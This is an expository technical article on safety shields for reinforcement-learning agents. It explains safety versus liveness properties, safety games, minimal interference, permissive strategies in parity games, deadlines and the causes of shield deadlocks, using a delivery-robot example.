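# Why safety shields cannot make an agent progress, and what closes the liveness gap

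## Shields, safety and liveness

A shield is software that stands between an agent and its environment and removes or replaces any action that would break a formally stated rule. Engineers use shields for agents whose behaviour they cannot verify directly, above all those trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such an agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, so it will sometimes try harmful ones, and nothing guarantees that it will have stopped by the end of training. To provide that guarantee, designers compute a shield from a specification of what must never happen and a model of how the environment can respond, then run it alongside the agent during both training and use.

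A shield guarantees that a delivery robot will not drive into a wall, but not that it will ever deliver anything. This is the difference between safety and liveness properties, a distinction that is older than shielding and comes from the study of concurrent programs. Roughly, a safety property rules out something bad, and a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually.

### Where the shield sits

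At each discrete step, the agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states with one starting state, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

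A complete behaviour of such a system is an infinite sequence of states and actions, s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ a₂ …. Real runs end, but treating them as infinite avoids separate cases for finite and infinite runs. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) let a program that stops repeat its last state for ever, and the same convention works for agents.

Shields were first added to reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to learning agents and described two ways to use them. In the first, now usually called pre-shielding, the shield removes the unsafe actions from those available and the agent chooses from the rest. In the second, post-shielding, the agent chooses from all available actions, and the shield replaces its choice with a safe action only if the choice is unsafe.

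Pre-shields and post-shields use the same computation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a pre-shield as a function from states to sets of permitted actions. A post-shield also needs a rule for picking one permitted action when it overrules the agent. Any such rule preserves safety, and Alshiekh and colleagues leave the replacement "arbitrary but fixed". They also let the agent submit a ranking of several actions. The shield takes the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes another only if every ranked action is unsafe.

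These details affect how well the agent does its job, but not whether it stays safe. In one of their experiments, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order while another agent circled the middle of the grid. Of the four post-shielded learners, only the one that ranked three actions and was not penalised for corrected choices found the best path. Shields still often help learning. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while a second drone tried to collide with it. The shielded learner never violated safety and converged in a fraction of the unshielded learner's time, because the shield already handled the hard part of the task.

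A shield is computed from a specification that is independent of the agent's objective. Designers regard this separation as a virtue because the shield handles safety and the learner handles performance. It also keeps the computation small, since the shield's model can omit anything irrelevant to safety. Könighofer and colleagues list the temperature and the position of the goal among the features that a drone's shield may leave out. Without the goal's position, the shield cannot determine whether an action brings the drone closer to its destination.

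### The two kinds of property

Alpern and Schneider treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. "Never collide" is the set of all sequences that contain no collision. A system has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. Their sequences contain only states, but nothing changes if each element is a state-action pair. S* is the set of finite sequences and Sω the set of infinite ones. For a sequence σ, σᵢ is its first i states, and αβ is the finite sequence α followed by the infinite sequence β.

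A property P is a safety property if

for every σ in Sω that is not in P, there is an i ≥ 0 such that for every β in Sω, σᵢβ is not in P.

Every violation of a safety property occurs within some finite stretch of behaviour, and no continuation can repair it. A collision, for example, happens at an identifiable step, and nothing afterwards undoes it.

A property P is a liveness property if

for every α in S*, there is a β in Sω such that αβ is in P.

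With a liveness property, every finite stretch of behaviour can still be extended to satisfy the property. A robot that has not arrived after a thousand steps may arrive on the next one. Alpern and Schneider argue that no looser definition could be right. If some finite beginning could not be extended to satisfy the property, that beginning would be a "bad thing" which the property forbids, so the property would be partly one of safety. They also considered stricter definitions, such as one that requires a single continuation β to work after every beginning, but rejected them because they exclude requirements that plainly call for something good to happen eventually. They do not claim to prove that their definition captures the intuition, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are not precise notions.

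In both definitions, β ranges over all sequences, including those the actual machine could never produce. The classification therefore doesn't depend on whether a particular robot can still meet the requirement. "Eventually arrive" is a liveness property even for a robot locked in a room away from its destination.

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L be the set of all sequences that are either in P or outside P̄. The sequences in both P̄ and L are exactly those in P, so it remains only to show that L is a liveness property. If it were not, some finite beginning α would have no extension in L, so every extension of α would lie in P̄ but not in P. Removing these extensions from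 P̄ would leave a smaller set that still contains P. This set would still be a safety property, because the removal only adds α to the list of bad things. That contradicts the choice of P̄ as the smallest safety property containing P, so L is a liveness property.

For "arrive without colliding", the construction gives "never collide" as P̄, because any beginning without a collision can still continue to an arrival. It gives "arrive or collide" as L, though the simpler "eventually arrive" works equally well as the liveness half. Some splits are useless. The same paper shows that if there are at least two states, every property, even "never collide", is also the intersection of two liveness properties. P̄ is useful to a designer because it is the strongest safety requirement that P implies.

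A practical way to sort a requirement is to ask what evidence would prove that a system had broken it.

| Requirement | What a violation looks like | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Never collide | A finite run that ends in a collision | Safety |
| Once the valve opens, keep it open for three seconds | A finite run in which the valve closes too early | Safety |
| Arrive within 30 minutes | 30 minutes without an arrival | Safety |
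| Eventually arrive | Only an infinite run without an arrival | Liveness |
| Arrive again and again, for ever | Only an infinite run with finitely many arrivals | Liveness |
| Arrive without colliding | A collision, or an infinite run without an arrival | Neither; the intersection of one of each |

Könighofer and colleagues give "arrive within 30 minutes" as an example of a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand for progress. The definition fits because once 30 minutes have passed without an arrival, nothing that happens later can satisfy the requirement. Any fixed time limit has this effect, which is why some designers use deadlines to enforce progress. Without a time limit, the requirement becomes a liveness property. No finite run can then prove a violation, so there is never a point at which a shield could prevent one by blocking a particular action.

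A process that gets stuck can violate either a safety property or a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock as a safety property, because a deadlock is a definite event. They count freedom from starvation, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often, as a liveness property. The good thing it requires is an endless series of events, and no single event is enough to satisfy it.

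### The safety game

A shield needs more than a list of bad states. A car stopped a metre from a wall is safe, but a car heading for the wall at motorway speed from the same distance will hit it whatever the driver does. The shield therefore has to block the action that makes the collision unavoidable, which may come many steps earlier. Designers find that action by solving a safety game.

The game is between a controller, which represents the agent, and the environment. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026), the controller picks an action a in the current state s, and the environment then picks the next state from T(s, a), the non-empty set of successors that the model allows. The controller wins if the play never enters a bad state. Treating the environment as an adversary covers every case the model allows, however unlikely. In Alshiekh and colleagues'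 version, the environment moves first, so the controller sees the environment's latest move before choosing an action.

In this setting, a strategy assigns a set of permitted actions to each history of play. It is winning if every play that follows it avoids the bad states and it always leaves the controller at least one permitted action. The safe region, which game theorists call the winning region, is the set of all states from which the controller can avoid the bad states forever, whatever the environment does.

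Computing the safe region means working backwards from the bad states. Let D₀ be the set of bad states, and let

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ together with every state s in which, for each action a, some state in T(s, a) belongs to Dₙ.

Each round adds the states from which the environment can force play into the set built so far. There are finitely many states, so some round eventually adds none. The states outside the final set form the safe region W. In a state s of W, the shield permits an action a exactly when all of T(s, a) lies inside W. Könighofer and colleagues note that the computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph. In their drone example, a southwest wind can push the drone diagonally. A cell beside a building joins the dangerous states in the first round because the wind can carry the drone into the building whether the drone heads north or east.

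Cano and colleagues run the same computation on actions instead of states. Their algorithm first deletes every action that could lead directly to a violation. A state with no actions left then counts as unsafe, so the algorithm deletes the actions that could lead to it and repeats the process. It has to stop, since it can delete an action from a given state only once. Inside the safe region, a shield can always allow at least one action, because a state that loses its last action drops out of the region.

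A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows how far ahead a shield looks. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear on the valve, each new setting must last at least three seconds. Three seconds of full inflow with no outflow add 6 litres, so the computed shield does not allow the valve to open when the level is above 93, although the tank is not yet full and opening the valve breaks no rule in itself. The game used to compute this shield has 602 states, most of them winning for the controller.

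Blocking every action but one would often be safe as well, so correctness alone does not determine the shield. A shield must also satisfy minimal interference, which means it intervenes only when the specification would otherwise be violated. The shield just described meets this condition. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that if this shield blocks an action, the model must allow the environment to force a violation after that action. Some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far would then produce the violation with positive probability, however carefully the agent behaved afterwards, so any correct shield would have to block the action too. A shield is maximally permissive if it allows every behaviour that any correct shield could allow, and in a safety game the maximally permissive winning strategy gives the minimally interfering shield.

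All of this holds relative to the model, so the shield does not protect against harms from the environment that the model leaves out. Where worst-case reasoning would forbid too much, designers can instead permit an action if, with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the chance of reaching a bad state within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold. Games with other winning conditions also have winning regions. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, derives its shield from a specification that includes recurring goals, so the shield also blocks actions that could force the agent into a loop that never visits one of those goals.

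### A delivery robot

A small example shows what a safety shield does and what it does not do. A robot must carry a parcel from a depot to a goal behind a door. At each step the robot chooses one action, and the environment then determines whether the door is open.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | wait | Depot |
| Depot | go | Door |
| Depot | hide | Nook |
| Door | try | Goal if the door is open, otherwise Door |
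| Door | back | Depot |
| Door | force | Crash |
| Nook | wait | Nook |
| Goal | return | Depot |

Crash is the only bad state, and a run that enters it stays there. The example has two versions. In the adversarial version, the environment chooses at each step whether the door is open or shut, and may keep it shut forever. In the probabilistic version, the door is open with probability 1/2 at each step, independently of the past.

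Solving the safety game takes one round. D₀ contains only Crash, and another state would join it only if every one of its actions could lead to Crash. Each of the other states has an action that cannot: wait at Depot, try or back at Door, wait at Nook, and return at Goal. The safe region is therefore every state but Crash. Of the eight actions in the table, the shield blocks only force at Door, because its only outcome is Crash. It permits wait, go and hide at Depot, try and back at Door, wait at Nook, and return at Goal. It permits the same actions in the probabilistic version, since the game depends on which outcomes are possible and not on how likely they are.

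The region is so large because the robot can always retreat from the door. If force were the only action at Door, the first round would add Door to the dangerous states. The second round would add nothing, since a robot at Depot can still wait or hide. The shield would then have to block go at Depot, one step before the crash could occur, which would keep the robot safe but leave it no route to the goal.

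In the original example, a pre-shield at Door allows the robot only *try* and *back*. A post-shield lets the robot choose any action, but replaces *force* with *try* or *back*. Either replacement is correct because both keep the robot out of Crash, even though *try* gives it a chance of reaching the goal and *back* moves it away. Neither kind of shield intervenes at Depot. Waiting there leads only to Depot, which is safe, so minimal interference requires the shield to let the robot wait as often as it chooses.

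## Why blocking actions cannot force progress

The delivery robot may wait at Depot for ever because nothing in its shield's specification concerns the goal. The obvious repair is to add "eventually reach Goal" to the specification and compute the shield again. For a minimally interfering shield this achieves much less than one might hope, because of an argument with three premises:

1. At every step, a shield has to respond on the basis of the finite history so far.
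2. No finite history violates a liveness property.
3. A minimally interfering shield acts only against a violation that is otherwise certain.

Such a shield therefore never intervenes to enforce a liveness property. Each premise has exceptions, though, and shields that do ensure progress depend on them.

### Predicting the agent

After the robot has waited at Depot a thousand times, the shield's record of those waits does not show what the robot will do at step 1,001. The shield also has a model of the environment, which shows which states can follow each action, but it usually has no model of the agent. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes shields as treating the agent's policy as a black box. The shield can therefore determine from its model that *go* leads to Door, but not whether the robot will ever choose *go*.

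A shield with access to the policy could sometimes do better. Suppose the robot's policy is fixed, deterministic and dependent only on the current state. One wait at Depot then proves that the robot will wait there forever, because the state has not changed and so neither will its choice. If the policy also uses finite memory, the shield needs to see the same combination of state and memory contents twice. In both cases, a finite history shows that the robot will repeat the same behaviour forever, so the shield would have good reason to intervene.

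Few learning agents meet these conditions. Training changes the policy, so past choices are weak evidence of later ones. Anand and colleagues also point out that modern reinforcement learning algorithms typically produce policies that choose at random among actions. Suppose a robot at Depot picks *go* with probability 1/100 and otherwise waits. It eventually leaves with probability 1, but it has a better than one in three chance of waiting for its first hundred steps, and an observer could not then distinguish it from a robot that never leaves.

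### What a finite history can prove

The definition of a liveness property counts continuations that the environment could never produce, but a shield can use its model to rule these out.

The action *hide* takes the robot to Nook, which it can never leave. One can write down a continuation of the history "Depot, *hide*, Nook" that reaches Goal, but the model doesn't allow any such continuation. A shield whose specification includes the goal may therefore block *hide* without violating minimal interference, because failure is certain afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it reaches its destination. They add that, under certain assumptions, this kind of blocking is enough to ensure a liveness property. One such assumption is that the agent explores by occasionally taking a random action, so that it eventually tries every action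 the shield allows.

Without an assumption of that sort, blocking *hide* does not get the robot out of Depot. After any number of waits, the robot is still at Depot, *go* is still available, and the goal is as reachable as it was at the start. The premise about finite histories therefore has to be restricted to cases where the goal remains reachable in the model. In those cases, no finite history proves that an agent with an unknown policy will fail to reach it. In a safety game, there is always a particular action that lets the environment force the violation, and the shield blocks that action. An endless wait contains no such action, because only the whole sequence of waits is a failure.

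The adversarial version of the example raises a separate difficulty, because the environment may keep the door shut for ever. Neither the robot nor a shield can then guarantee arrival. In the probabilistic version, the robot can reach Goal with probability 1 by going to Door and trying until the door opens. The arguments below use the probabilistic version unless otherwise stated.

### Why any intervention may be premature

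*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) describes a shield that corrects an output only if it is "wrong", meaning that afterwards the environment can force a violation, and that deviates from the system's outputs as rarely as possible. The paper's reason for this minimal interference is that the system may be satisfying other requirements that the shield's specification leaves out, and each unnecessary correction puts those at risk. For example, the delivery robot might be waiting because a second robot is blocking the corridor. If the shield's model contains no second robot, a shield that pushes the first one out of Depot does harm.

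Könighofer and colleagues point out that to ensure a liveness property for an arbitrary agent, a shield must at some point enforce specific actions. Any such intervention may be premature, because the agent might have satisfied the property by itself later.

One can prove this by comparing two kinds of robot, one that waits n times and then goes, and one that waits for ever. Their histories are identical up to the end of the nth wait, so a shield has to treat them identically until then. If the shield's rule for intervening never triggers on a robot that has only waited, the robot that waits for ever never arrives. If the rule triggers after some number of waits, the shield also overrules a robot that was about to leave on the next step. Choosing the moment at random doesn't help, because a rule that is certain to intervene eventually has a positive chance of doing so by some particular step,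 and there is a robot that would have left just after that step.

A shield that stops a car short of a wall avoids this objection. The driver might have braked too, but the shield can wait until the last moment when braking is still certain to work. A liveness property has no such moment. The robot can leave Depot after a million waits as easily as after one, so postponing the intervention by one more step always looks reasonable.

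A shield can force a robot to leave Depot by blocking *wait* and *hide*, which leaves only *go*, but the specification sets no step at which the shield must do this. Könighofer and colleagues mention that the timing could be settled by assigning one penalty to interference and another to violations, and letting the shield trade them off.

### No maximally permissive shield for reaching a goal

For safety, a maximally permissive shield always exists. It combines all the correct shields and permits an action whenever at least one of them does. Every action that a correct shield permits leads only to states in the safe region, so a run of the combined shield stays in that region and never reaches a bad state, even if it follows different shields at different steps. The combined shield is therefore correct, and no correct shield permits an action that it blocks.

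When the task is to reach a goal, there may be no shield that is both correct and maximally permissive. Call a shield correct for the goal if every admissible policy reaches Goal with probability 1. For each number n, let shield Sₙ permit exactly one course of action: wait n times at Depot, then go, then try until the door opens. Every Sₙ is correct. Suppose a correct shield M permitted everything that any correct shield permits. After k waits, M would have to permit another wait, because Sₖ₊₁ does. This holds for every k, so a policy that always waits would be admissible under M. That policy never reaches Goal, so M is not correct, and no maximally permissive shield for the goal exists.

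No correct shield is more permissive than all the others, and there isn't even one that can't be made more permissive. A correct shield cannot let the robot wait forever, so it must block *wait* after some number m of waits. A new shield could permit one more wait and then behave as the old one did after m waits. It would still be correct and would permit strictly more. Designers can therefore always loosen a correct shield by one more wait, but they cannot remove the limit on waiting.

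Safety properties are preserved in the limit. If every finite prefix of an infinite run is free of collisions, so is the whole run. Arrival is not preserved in this way. The run "wait n times, then go and arrive" succeeds for every n, and as n grows it matches the endless wait on longer and longer prefixes, but the endless wait never arrives.

### What parity games offer instead

The depot example is typical. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, proved that, among parity games, only safety games have a largest winning strategy. Parity games are two-player games on a finite graph where each position has a number. The controller wins an infinite play if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Parity games can encode every winning condition that a finite automaton can check on infinite runs. The delivery task becomes a parity game if Goal has the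 number 0, every other state has the number 1, and a play that reaches Goal stays there.

The paper compares strategies by the sets of plays they allow. Its proof considers a game in which some infinite path stays in winning positions but still loses, as the endless wait does. Some winning strategy allows any given finite beginning of that path, because the controller can follow the path that far and then switch to a strategy that wins from there. A largest winning strategy would have to allow every such beginning, and therefore the whole losing path, which no winning strategy can allow. So a game with a largest winning strategy has no such path. Staying in winning positions is then enough to win, which makes the game effectively a safety game.

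One example is a game with three positions, numbered 2, 2 and 1, in which the controller makes every move and wins if play passes through the position numbered 1 only finitely often. A strategy can allow the risky move as long as play has passed through that position fewer than five times. The limit of five is arbitrary, and a limit of six would allow more.

Bernet and colleagues therefore set a more modest target. They call a strategy permissive if it allows every play that any memoryless winning strategy allows, where a memoryless strategy depends only on the current position. They prove that every parity game has a permissive strategy with finite memory. Under a memoryless winning strategy, play can't return to a position with an odd number p unless it passes a smaller number on the way. Otherwise it could repeat the same cycle for ever and lose. So between visits to smaller numbers, play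 visits positions numbered p at most as many times as there are such positions. Their construction keeps one counter for each odd number, with that limit, and treats an overflow as a bad state. This produces a safety game whose largest winning strategy is a permissive strategy for the original game.

For the delivery robot, suppose the door always opens, so that only the robot's choices matter. Four states have the number 1 (Depot, Door, Nook and Crash), so the counter allows four visits to such states before Goal. The direct route uses two of them, one at Depot and one at Door. The robot may use the other two by waiting twice, or by going to Door, back to Depot and out again. After that, the shield permits only the direct route. It blocks *hide* and *force* from the start, since neither leads to Goal before the counter overflows.

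The shield now forces the robot to arrive purely by blocking actions, but it also overrules a robot that would have waited three times and then left. The limit of four comes from the size of the graph, not from the delivery task. Bernet and colleagues note that their approach extends to all strategies that use a larger fixed amount of memory. This would raise the limit, but every finite limit excludes some policy that would have succeeded. Excluding such policies is a bigger drawback than the computation. The safety game can be exponentially larger than the original game, but their algorithm avoids storing it and takes no longer than the best method then known for finding only the winning positions.

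Another option is to rank strategies by a number. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) scores a strategy by the average number, or weight, of the transitions it blocks, and looks for a winning strategy with the best score. The paper places this problem in both NP and coNP, which means, roughly, that a short certificate can confirm either answer to its yes-or-no version. Any two strategies can be compared by score, even when each allows plays that the other blocks. The designer then has to accept that the average is a fair measure of how much freedom the agent has lost.

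### Deadlines

A counter that overflows is in effect a deadline, and a deadline turns arrival into a safety property. Suppose again that the door always opens, and require the robot to arrive within ten steps. The direct route takes two steps, so the shield permits up to eight waits, then allows only *go* and then only *try*. This is an ordinary safety shield, and it interferes only as much as the deadline requires.

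Humphrey and colleagues' main example, a drone on a surveillance mission, has six requirements, including deadlines of this kind. If a ground sensor reports a possible target, the drone should visit a suitable waypoint within seven steps. Once its battery is low, it should return to a landing site within ten steps. Both rules require progress, but the time limits let Humphrey and colleagues treat them as safety properties.

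A deadline may be impossible to guarantee, or it may be the wrong length. Suppose the door opens with probability only 1/2 on each try. A robot that has ten steps and leaves Depot at once gets nine tries, and all nine fail with probability 1/512. More steps would lower this probability but never bring it to zero, so no shield can guarantee arrival by any deadline. A probabilistic shield can tolerate a small risk instead. With a threshold of 5 percent, it permits four waits, which leave five tries and a 1/32 chance of missing the deadline. It blocks a fifth wait, which would raise the chance to 1/16. Even this shield can run out of permitted actions. If the first of the five tries fails, the chance of missing the deadline rises to at least 1/16 whatever the robot does next, so the shield needs a fallback, such as allowing only the action with the lowest risk.

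Some limits on the shield's own behaviour are also impossible to meet. Earlier work introduced *k*-stabilizing shields, which may depart from the system's commands for at most *k* consecutive steps after a wrong output and must then hand back control. Humphrey and colleagues show that no such shield exists for the surveillance example. The drone has to leave a restricted zone within two steps, so when the planner orders it to stay, the shield sends it to a neighbouring waypoint instead. The planner keeps issuing commands as if the drone were still in the zone. If the operator then keeps changing the destination, the drone's actual position can lag behind its assumed position for ever. Humphrey and colleagues therefore replace the limit with a weaker requirement. When the shield can't guarantee recovery within any number of steps, it picks the correction that ends the deviation soonest for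 some possible future commands. Handing back control is also a form of progress, and in such cases it depends on the operator and planner cooperating.

Choosing the length of a deadline formally is harder, because the requirement "eventually arrive" does not determine one. A short deadline overrules patient policies that would have succeeded, while a long one leaves an agent stuck for longer. If the parcel contains medicine that spoils after an hour, the deadline follows from the task. Otherwise the designer has to pick a number and accept that the shield will sometimes intervene too early.

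### Enforcement beyond safety

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program's steps and halting the program before a step that would break a rule. Writers on shielding sometimes treat this as a limit on all runtime enforcement, but the result covers only this kind of monitor. Such a monitor evaluates each run separately. It cannot allow a bad beginning on the chance that a good ending will follow, because the program might stop first, and it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions imply that the rule is a safety property. For example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can still stop and do nothing. Schneider also found that reporting a bad step so that the program can substitute another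 does not enlarge the class of enforceable properties. He excluded mechanisms with information about possible future behaviour and left open how much more they could enforce.

Monitors that can also edit a run enforce more. For example, a monitor can hold back a customer's payment until the seller has provided the service, then let both through. This enforces the liveness property "every payment is eventually followed by service." The technique can enforce infinite renewal properties, which an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. These include all safety properties but only some liveness properties. For instance, if each new customer pays before the previous one has been served, every customer may eventually be served while some service is always outstanding, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release everything. The technique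 also works only if the program can continue while the monitor withholds its actions. A delivery robot can't do that, because the door responds only to an actual attempt to open it.

Unlike a halting monitor, a shield can replace an action immediately and has a model of what each action does. That is enough to enforce reaching a goal. If the shield replaces every choice at Depot with *go* and every choice at Door with *try*, the robot reaches Goal with probability 1, whatever its policy. But the shield then no longer interferes minimally. If it is the simplest kind of shield, where the permitted actions depend only on the current state, it can guarantee reaching Goal only by leaving the agent no choices until then. It can't permit *wait* at Depot, because some policy would wait forever, or *back* at Door, because some policy would go back and forth forever. It can't permit *hide* or *force*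 either, so exactly one action remains in each state before Goal.

A shield can be less strict if it has memory, as the counting construction shows, or if it influences the agent's choices without dictating them. Anand and colleagues do the latter with strategy templates, which compactly describe many winning strategies. They wrote in 2025 that shielding already trained policies for liveness had remained "largely unaddressed", for two reasons that correspond to the two arguments above. Liveness properties do not readily yield the permissive strategies that minimal interference requires, and whether they hold can be determined only in the infinite limit, while a shield has only a finite history.

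## When a shield leaves no permitted action

In a deadlock, the shield permits no action at all. A pre-shield then gives the agent an empty list of actions, and a post-shield has nothing to put in place of the action it rejects. The robot that waits at Depot forever is not deadlocked. Its shield permits *wait*, *go* and *hide*, but the robot never picks the useful one. Nook is not a deadlock either, even though the robot can never leave it, because the shield still permits *wait* there.

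A designer can look for deadlocks before the robot moves, because they depend only on the shield and its model. Whether the robot waits forever depends on its policy, which the shield usually has no access to. An exact safety shield has no deadlocks, and a short proof shows which assumptions this requires.

### Why an exact shield never deadlocks

Suppose every state in the model has at least one action and every action has at least one successor. As in the safety game, we work backwards from the bad states until a round adds no new dangerous states. Let D be the final set of dangerous states, and let W, the safe region, be the set of all other states.

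Take any state s in W. If every action in s could lead to a state in D, the next round would add s to D. But no further round adds anything, so s has at least one action a for which T(s, a) contains no state in D. All of T(s, a) then lies in W, which is the condition for the shield to permit a. Whatever the environment does next, the new state is also in W, so the same argument applies there, and a run that starts in W never reaches a deadlock.

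Control theorists call a set with this property controlled-invariant. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses the largest such set that contains no failure states. The paper proves that the policies limited to the set's safe actions are the largest collection of policies that stay safe forever from every state in the set.

Each of the following cases breaks one of the proof's conditions.

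### Checking one step ahead

The shield that needs the least computation blocks an action only if it could lead directly to a bad state. We can add a state called Ledge to the example, along with a new action at Depot, *climb*, that leads to it. At Ledge, the robot has two actions, *jump* and *slide*, and both lead to Crash. The shield permits *climb* because Ledge is not itself a bad state. Once the robot is there, the shield blocks both *jump* and *slide*, so the robot has no permitted action.

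The full computation catches this. Its first round adds Ledge to the dangerous states, so the shield blocks *climb*.

Looking a few more steps ahead does not reliably fix this. If a row of n ledges replaces Ledge, each with a single action that leads to the next ledge, or from the last one to Crash, then Crash is n + 1 steps from Depot. A shield that looks k steps ahead permits *climb* whenever k is at most n, then blocks the robot's only action as soon as Crash is within k steps. A longer lookahead stops the robot earlier in the row but still leaves it with no permitted action. Only a lookahead longer than the row prevents the deadlock, and running the computation until it adds nothing guarantees a long enough lookahead.

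### States without actions

Suppose that hiding switches the robot off, so Nook has no actions. Whether Nook counts as safe then depends on how the designer defines safety. If a state is safe whenever the agent can keep the probability of reaching a bad state at zero, Nook is safe, because no run that ends there reaches Crash. The shield therefore permits *hide*, and the robot ends up with no permitted action, although the shield has blocked nothing.

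The backward computation gives the opposite answer. It adds a state to the dangerous set if every action in that state could lead into the set, which is trivially true of a state with no actions. Nook therefore joins the dangerous set in the first round, and the shield blocks *hide*. A designer can also adopt Alpern and Schneider's convention for programs that stop, and let the last state repeat forever. The original example does this by giving Nook the action *wait*, which makes Nook a trap instead of a deadlock.

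A different error occurs when the model lists no successors for an action. All of its successors then trivially lie in W, so the shield permits it. Cano and colleagues prevent this by requiring every action to have at least one successor.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) states that shields which only avoid bad states "may block all actions and create deadlocks". This seems to contradict the proof above, but the conventions above help to explain it. The agent in that paper cannot observe the state directly, so the shield works with belief supports, the sets of states the agent might be in. Using belief supports does not by itself cause deadlocks, because a finite model has finitely many of them and the proof works for them as it does for states, provided each has an available action.

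The remark is nevertheless true of shields as Carr and colleagues define them. Their shield assigns a set of allowed actions to each belief support, and from a winning belief support every allowed action must lead only to winning ones. An empty set meets this condition because it contains no action that could violate it, so even a function that allows no actions anywhere counts as a shield. They prove that every admissible policy avoids the bad states, but for this shield the theorem holds only because no admissible policy exists.

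Some shields used in practice are stricter than the exact one. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies under partial observability is hard or even undecidable, and that designers can instead build conservative shields that under-approximate the safe actions. If the approximation leaves out every safe action in some state, that state becomes a deadlock. Too small a region has the same effect. A shield that confines the robot to Goal alone must block *return*, the only action there, because it leads to Depot, which is safe but outside the region.

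Carr and colleagues respond by adding the goal to the specification, which keeps the agent out of dead ends. This excludes a Nook without actions, since the goal is unreachable from there, but it still allows a shield that permits nothing, because such a shield also meets their definition for the stronger specification. As before, an exact shield for the stronger specification is free of deadlock. If some policy avoids the bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1, its first action can lead only to states from which this is still possible, so the shield permits that action.

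### Shields built separately

Suppose two teams each build a shield for the delivery robot, and both shields prevent crashes. The corridor team also forbids *back* at Door, because a second robot often follows close behind, so its shield permits only *try* there. The door team forbids *try* to protect the door's motor, so its shield permits only *back* there. Neither shield has a deadlock by itself, and both permit *go* at Depot. With both in force, the robot moves to Door and has no permitted action.

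Computing one shield for both rules ensures that the robot always has a permitted action. Every action at Door breaks at least one rule, so this shield treats Door as a dangerous state and blocks *go*. As a result, the robot never delivers anything.

*Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) gives a similar example of a robot that starts in a particular room. When the robot senses a person, one rule forbids it from being in that room and another requires it to stay where it is. It cannot obey both if a person appears while it is in the room. The paper's aim is to find the smallest set of requirements that explains such a failure, which here leaves out a third rule that the camera must always be on. A mine pump that must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane has the same problem, which designers usually solve by assuming that high water and methane never occur together.

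*Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies independently designed controllers, each with its own objective, that take turns choosing the next step. It shows that such controllers cannot in general guarantee safety under random scheduling without communicating. In the paper's protocol, the controllers share their sets of safe actions at every step, and the one whose turn it is chooses from the intersection. This works only if the intersection is never empty, and it can become empty even when some run satisfies every rule. The delivery robot could satisfy both teams by waiting at Depot for ever, yet the two shields still let it walk into a deadlock. The paper proves the protocol correct under assumptions it describes as mild, which must exclude cases like this one.

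### Risk thresholds

In a safety game, every outcome of a permitted action is in the safe region. If a shield tolerates some risk, it limits only a probability averaged over outcomes, so the closure proof no longer works.

This is why the delivery robot's shield with a 5 percent threshold for missing a deadline could run out of permitted actions. Suppose the same threshold applies to the risk of a crash. One action leads with probability 0.08 to a state where even the safest action carries a crash risk of 0.5, and otherwise to a state with no crash risk. Its total risk is 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the shield permits it. The robot then has an 8 percent chance of reaching a state where every action exceeds the threshold and the shield permits none.

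In a thought experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, the specification limits the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps to 0.1. At each step, the agent can choose a safe action A or a risky action B, and it meets the specification if it takes B at most once. The designer must decide whether the shield should allow B in the second state.

- It can allow B, since the agent can still meet the specification by choosing A from then on. But the same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent may take B every time and violate the specification.
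- It can allow B only if the agent did not take it in the first state. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields of this kind as conservative and hard to compute, and note that they hold past risks against the agent even when nothing went wrong.
- It can forbid B altogether. This works here because A is always available, but in general it leads to states where the shield blocks every action even though safe policies exist. If every action in some state carries a small risk, a policy that takes the risk once may meet the specification, but the rule leaves it nothing to choose.

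Könighofer and colleagues prefer the first answer, and accept that the resulting shield does not guarantee the overall limit.

Deadlocks disappear if the threshold is relative. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, let r(a) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state after action a, and r* the smallest r(a) among the actions available in the current state. For a chosen δ between 0 and 1, their shield permits a exactly when

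δ · r(a) ≤ r*.

The least risky action always passes this test, so the shielded model is free of deadlock if and only if the original model is, as Jansen and colleagues prove. In the unlucky state above, where r* is 0.5, a δ of 0.8 permits every action with a risk of at most 0.625. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives deadlock freedom as a reason for using relative thresholds.

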